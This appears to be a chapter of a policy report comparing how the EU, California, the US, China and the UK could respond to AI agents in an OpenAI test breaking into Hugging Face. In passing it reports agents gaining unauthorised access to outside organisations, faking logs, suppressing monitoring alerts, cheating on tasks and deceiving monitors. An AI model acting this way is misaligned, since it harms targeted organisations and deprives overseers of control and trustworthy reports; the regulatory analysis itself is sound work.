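OpenAI said it had been in touch with law enforcement and other authorities, but KQED doesn't report when. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*).

### What the EU's AI Office can do

The AI Office gained three main powers over providers of general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, 12 days after OpenAI's announcement.

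Under *Article 91* of the EU AI Act, the European Commission can demand documents and any other information it needs to judge whether a provider complies. If those are not enough, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model under *Article 92*, which lets it appoint independent experts and request access to the model, including its source code. *Article 93* lets it require a provider to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

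Under Article 93, officials can require measures to reduce a systemic risk only after an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern", which could slow them down. Suppose Alder, the invented company from earlier examples, admitted in its Model Report that its agent often evaded oversight. On a plain reading, the AI Office would still have to run its own evaluation before it could order Alder to fix the agent. It could restrict or withdraw the model without meeting that condition, but that is a much harsher step.

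The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the percentage applies once turnover exceeds €500 million. Christoph (2026) calculated in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* that the maximum for Alphabet, Google's parent company, would be more than €9 billion. Stan (2026) writes in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that refusing a request for information can by itself lead to a fine.

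The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* describes "technical compliance dialogues" as the AI Office's first choice, with formal powers for cases where they aren't enough. A provider can also offer to reduce a systemic risk, and the Commission can make that commitment binding and close the case. Christoph warns that if these dialogues produce only vague assurances, providers will conclude that the AI Office doesn't want a confrontation.

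The first formal requests went out on 24 August. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers in the EU, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the requests were less simple than their title, "Simple request for information". Providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their duties under Article 55. In May, Christoph had recommended early requests of this kind because they would show gaps in compliance before they became normal practice.

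Officials can also learn about problems from outsiders and employees. A panel of 60 independent experts supports the AI Office. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) announced separate channels for complaints, for companies that build on other firms' models, and for whistleblowers. Only the whistleblower channel accepts anonymous reports, according to PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems*. Anonymity could matter in a case like OpenAI's, where staff may know about a problem months before anyone else.

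National authorities enforce the rules for most other AI systems, including the recruitment tools that Article 14 will cover. 高 reported that by March 2026 only eight countries had told the Commission which body would be their single point of contact, although the deadline was August 2025.

### Incident deadlines in the EU

Companies that signed the safety and security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice have to report serious incidents by fixed deadlines. The time runs from when the company learns that its model was involved, according to the text by Samwald and colleagues:

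| What the model led to | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or a model copying out its own weights | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights obligations | 15 days |

A company must report a suspected incident if the suspicion is reasonably likely to be right. It must describe the harm, the chain of events and the model's part in it. It must then send updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. The final report must analyse the root cause, including the inputs the model received and any safeguards it got around. That analysis would give officials much of the evidence they need to tell misalignment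 from a security mistake.

The five-day deadline seems clearly to apply to the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI had signed the Code and knew by 21 July at the latest that its models were responsible, so a report would have been due by 26 July.

OpenAI may not have had to file its incident report. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* points out that Article 55's duties start when a model goes on the market, while OpenAI said the model mainly responsible was an internal research model it had never released. But the Code calls for signatories to report incidents "along the entire model lifecycle", which includes development before release, and OpenAI's flagship, GPT-5.6 Sol, was also involved. There is a reasonable case for a duty to report, but the rules are least clear about unreleased models, which are often a company's most capable.

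Even if OpenAI had missed a deadline in July, the Commission could not yet have fined it. According to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, the AI Office has since asked companies about security, external evaluation and how they monitor the use of models. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) quotes her as saying that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control". Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), as relayed by Bot Mutiny, reports that the requests concerned the Hugging Face break-in and a separate case in which an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The AI Office had found that the documents the companies supplied voluntarily were insufficient.

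Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers these incidents. If the companies win that argument, the EU will have strong powers over models that people can buy but much weaker ones over models that escape before release.

OpenAI did file an EU incident report on another case, in which its agents hijacked a German wiki. The Next Web notes that nobody has said which duty OpenAI filed it under. The agents stole nothing and caused no measurable harm, so none of the Code's deadlines clearly applied.

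### California: no report, then a lawsuit

California's SB 53 had been in force for more than six months when the break-in became public. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, an official from the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which receives incident reports, said the break-in "did not meet the threshold". Because nobody had died or been injured, the law would have required OpenAI to report it only if it involved deception that materially increased catastrophic risk.

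KQED reported that SB 53 excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, read the exclusion more narrowly, and the law's wording supports their reading. The exclusion covers evaluations designed to elicit the deception, while OpenAI's was designed to measure hacking. They thought it could be argued that the agents had deceived OpenAI, but that it would be harder to show that the incident demonstrated a material increase in catastrophic risk.

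They wrote in July and the official spoke in early August, both before METR and Redwood Research described the faked logs. That finding makes deception easier to prove, but judging whether catastrophic risk had risen materially would still require detailed evidence from inside OpenAI.

Arnold and Llerena see this as the main flaw in the state laws. A reporting duty should give the government information it lacks, but under these laws a company often needs that information to know whether it has to report. They propose making loss of control and model theft reportable even when no harm follows.

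The voluntary investigation was only a partial substitute. OpenAI limited METR and Redwood Research to an 18-day period, although it had noticed irregular activity in May. Mission Local reported that the investigators also agreed not to examine whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well the company had responded. Outsiders learned a lot about the agents' actions but much less about those of the company's managers.

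Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, believes his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the incident, though he has an interest in defending his own bill. SB 1047 would have required outside audits and a way to shut models down, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. OpenAI opposed SB 1047 but now wants stronger rules.

On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco. He already had some influence over the company because he had approved its restructuring in 2025 under a binding agreement with security commitments, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026). Boone's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports that Bonta accuses OpenAI of misleading the public and creating a "public nuisance", a legal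 term for conduct that endangers the public. He wants a judge to order the company to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones.

As Boone describes it, the case doesn't depend on SB 53's definition of an incident. Bonta can therefore argue that OpenAI's conduct was dangerous even if it had no duty to report the result. *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), from the California Attorney General's Office, focuses on the lack of adequate safeguards and monitoring. But public nuisance law contains no technical requirements for AI, so a judge would have to decide how much monitoring was enough.

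Much of the complaint concerns alignment. Bonta alleges that OpenAI's models fail to follow instructions, cheat on tasks and try to deceive the systems that monitor them. He also cites OpenAI's early October report that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts.

OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified. It said it takes misalignment seriously, has published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards, and will keep working with Bonta's office. The Anthropic and Meta cases show that other companies have had similar failures, but this doesn't rebut the allegation that OpenAI's safeguards were inadequate. The court has yet to decide.

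The case could also discourage other companies from disclosing similar incidents. OpenAI itself disclosed the break-in, and Bonta is now using its disclosures against it. Mandatory reporting would reduce this problem, because a company would then also risk a penalty for staying silent.

### Other powers in the United States

The US federal government has no general power to inspect or stop a frontier model. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, tests models under voluntary agreements with developers. OpenAI's *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* mentions the company's work with CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute. CAISI can tell a company that its model is dangerous, but can't order the company to change or withhold the model. Mission Local reported that after the break-in, members of Congress demanded key records from OpenAI with little success.

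Criminal law is a poor fit because the main federal computer-crime law is aimed at people who intentionally gain unauthorised access, and prosecutors would struggle to prove that intent if no person wanted the agents to attack. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute told KQED that if a foreign state had carried out the same attack, people would call it cyber-espionage and expect an indictment or sanctions.

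The state laws on frontier models have fairly small fines. California's limit is $1 million per violation. New York's will be $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

Older consumer laws can cost a company more. In June 2026 Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, over alleged harm from ChatGPT, and asked for up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). The maximum would be $1 billion if a court counted 100,000 affected users as separate violations, though courts may not count that way. At least eight states were suing OpenAI over ChatGPT by mid-November, Boone reported. These cases concern how a chatbot treats its users, so a victory for the states would do little to control agents inside a laboratory.

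### China

China's internet regulator has the strongest control over public launches, because it can delay a service's filing. After launch, the Interim Measures allow it to warn a provider, order corrections and suspend the service. Larger fines come from other laws. The Cybersecurity Law, as amended from January 2026, allows up to 10 million yuan (about $1.5 million) for the most serious failures. The law on personal information allows up to 50 million yuan or 5 percent of the previous year's turnover.

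China's regulator does not publish refused filings, so removals are easier to document. In June 2025 it announced that the first stage of a campaign against the misuse of AI had dealt with more than 3,500 AI products, including apps and agents. Developers can also face criminal charges. In September 2025 a Shanghai court sentenced two developers of a companion app, Alien Chat, to prison over its obscene content, and they appealed. These cases show that China punishes failures, but they mostly concern content and unregistered products rather than models that escape control.

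China's content exam and filing would not have applied to OpenAI's evaluation, because the public had no access to the agents. General cybersecurity rules might have applied. Since November 2025, network operators have had to report larger incidents to the authorities, usually within four hours. That duty would clearly apply to the company under attack. It might also apply to OpenAI, since the agents had broken through its own network first, but only if the damage was large enough.

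TC260's governance framework does describe models breaking out of test environments, but it is only guidance.

### The United Kingdom

The UK's AI Security Institute has more experience of testing frontier models than most regulators, but it has no legal power to demand access to a model or stop its release. Companies cooperate because they want the institute's expertise or the government's goodwill. When Anthropic did not give the institute access to Mythos 5.1 until after the model's release, the institute could not force it to do so earlier.

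Other British bodies do have legal powers, though not specifically over loss of control. Ofcom, which enforces the Online Safety Act, can fine a company up to £18 million or 10 percent of its worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. In November 2025 it issued a £50,000 fine to the operator of a website that made fake nude images, for failing to check users' ages. In January 2026 it opened an investigation into X over sexualised images made with its chatbot, Grok. The European Commission opened its own investigation the same month under the Digital Services Act, as Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) notes. The Information Commissioner's Office can fine organisations up to £17.5 million or 4 percent of turnover for misusing personal data.

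In its 2024 manifesto, the governing Labour Party promised binding rules for developers of the most powerful models, but the government has not introduced a bill.

If a British developer's agents had broken into Hugging Face, no AI rule would have required the developer to tell anyone. The company under attack would have had to tell the Information Commissioner's Office within 72 hours if the breach put people's personal data at risk. The cyber security bill now before Parliament would also apply its 24-hour reporting deadline to the organisations attacked. But a victim can report only what it knows, and Hugging Face detected the intrusion days before OpenAI linked the intrusion to its own test.

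### How the regimes compare

| | Access before release | Power to stop a model | Largest fine | Cases so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Model Report due by release; reach over unreleased models disputed | Can restrict, withdraw or recall | 3% of turnover or €15 million for general-purpose models | Information requests, including questions to OpenAI and Anthropic |
| China | Officials test public services before filing | Can withhold a filing or suspend a service | 10 million yuan under the Cybersecurity Law; 50 million yuan or 5% of turnover for personal data | Over 3,500 products dealt with in one campaign; prison sentences over one app |
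| UK | By agreement | None over frontier models as such | £18 million or 10% of revenue under the Online Safety Act | A £50,000 fine; an investigation into X over Grok |
| US federal government | By agreement | No general power | None specific to frontier models | None specific to frontier models |
| California | None | Through a court order | $1 million per violation of SB 53 | Suit against OpenAI under other laws |

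Ofcom could impose the largest fine in the British row for illegal content on a service the Act covers, but not for a model copying itself to an outside server. Of the four, only the EU has both a heavy fine and a power to recall a model that specifically cover loss of control.

### Whether a small office can deter large companies

Critics of the EU's approach say that powers without enough staff will deter few companies. The AI Office has 145 employees, including 34 in its regulation and compliance team and 38 in its safety team, according to Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* reported that the Commission expects to add about 40 posts to the two teams in 2027, but Soares notes that new posts depend on the EU's budget. Christoph cites a report that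 recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

One reply is that the office has few companies to watch. The Code's drafters assumed that 5 to 15 providers have the most capable models, which would give the safety team alone two to eight people for each provider. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the organisations that urged the Commission to use its powers actively, told Soares that the office should concentrate on those companies. The office can also hire independent experts and require the companies to produce most of the evidence.

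Large fines can also compensate for a low chance of punishment. Suppose Alder has a turnover of €20 billion and would save €10 million by skipping tests for deception. The maximum fine would be €600 million, so skipping the tests would lose Alder money on average if the chance of that fine were above about 1.7 percent. With a more realistic fine of €60 million, the chance would have to be above about 17 percent. In California, a single fine of $1 million would not cancel out the saving even if Alder were certain to be caught.

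Christoph offers some evidence from the Digital Services Act, under which the Commission opened proceedings against X within months. None of the early cases led to a fine in the first year, but he argues that platforms took compliance more seriously once they saw officials asking detailed questions.

Missing documents are easier to detect than misaligned models. A handful of officials can quickly see that a company hasn't sent a report. Finding out that an agent hides its actions in 2 percent of tasks takes thousands of test runs, people who can interpret them and a model that doesn't recognise the test. More funding for outside evaluators might help with this as much as more officials would.

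Staff numbers also matter less if leaders are unwilling to use the powers. After the EU announced an €890 million fine for Google under a different law, Trump accused it of "robbing" American companies and warned the EU of serious consequences. A large fine for OpenAI or Anthropic could bring a similar reaction. Touzet expects the first three to six months to shape enforcement for years. Four months had passed by early December, and the AI Office's only publicly known formal steps against providers of frontier models were requests for information.
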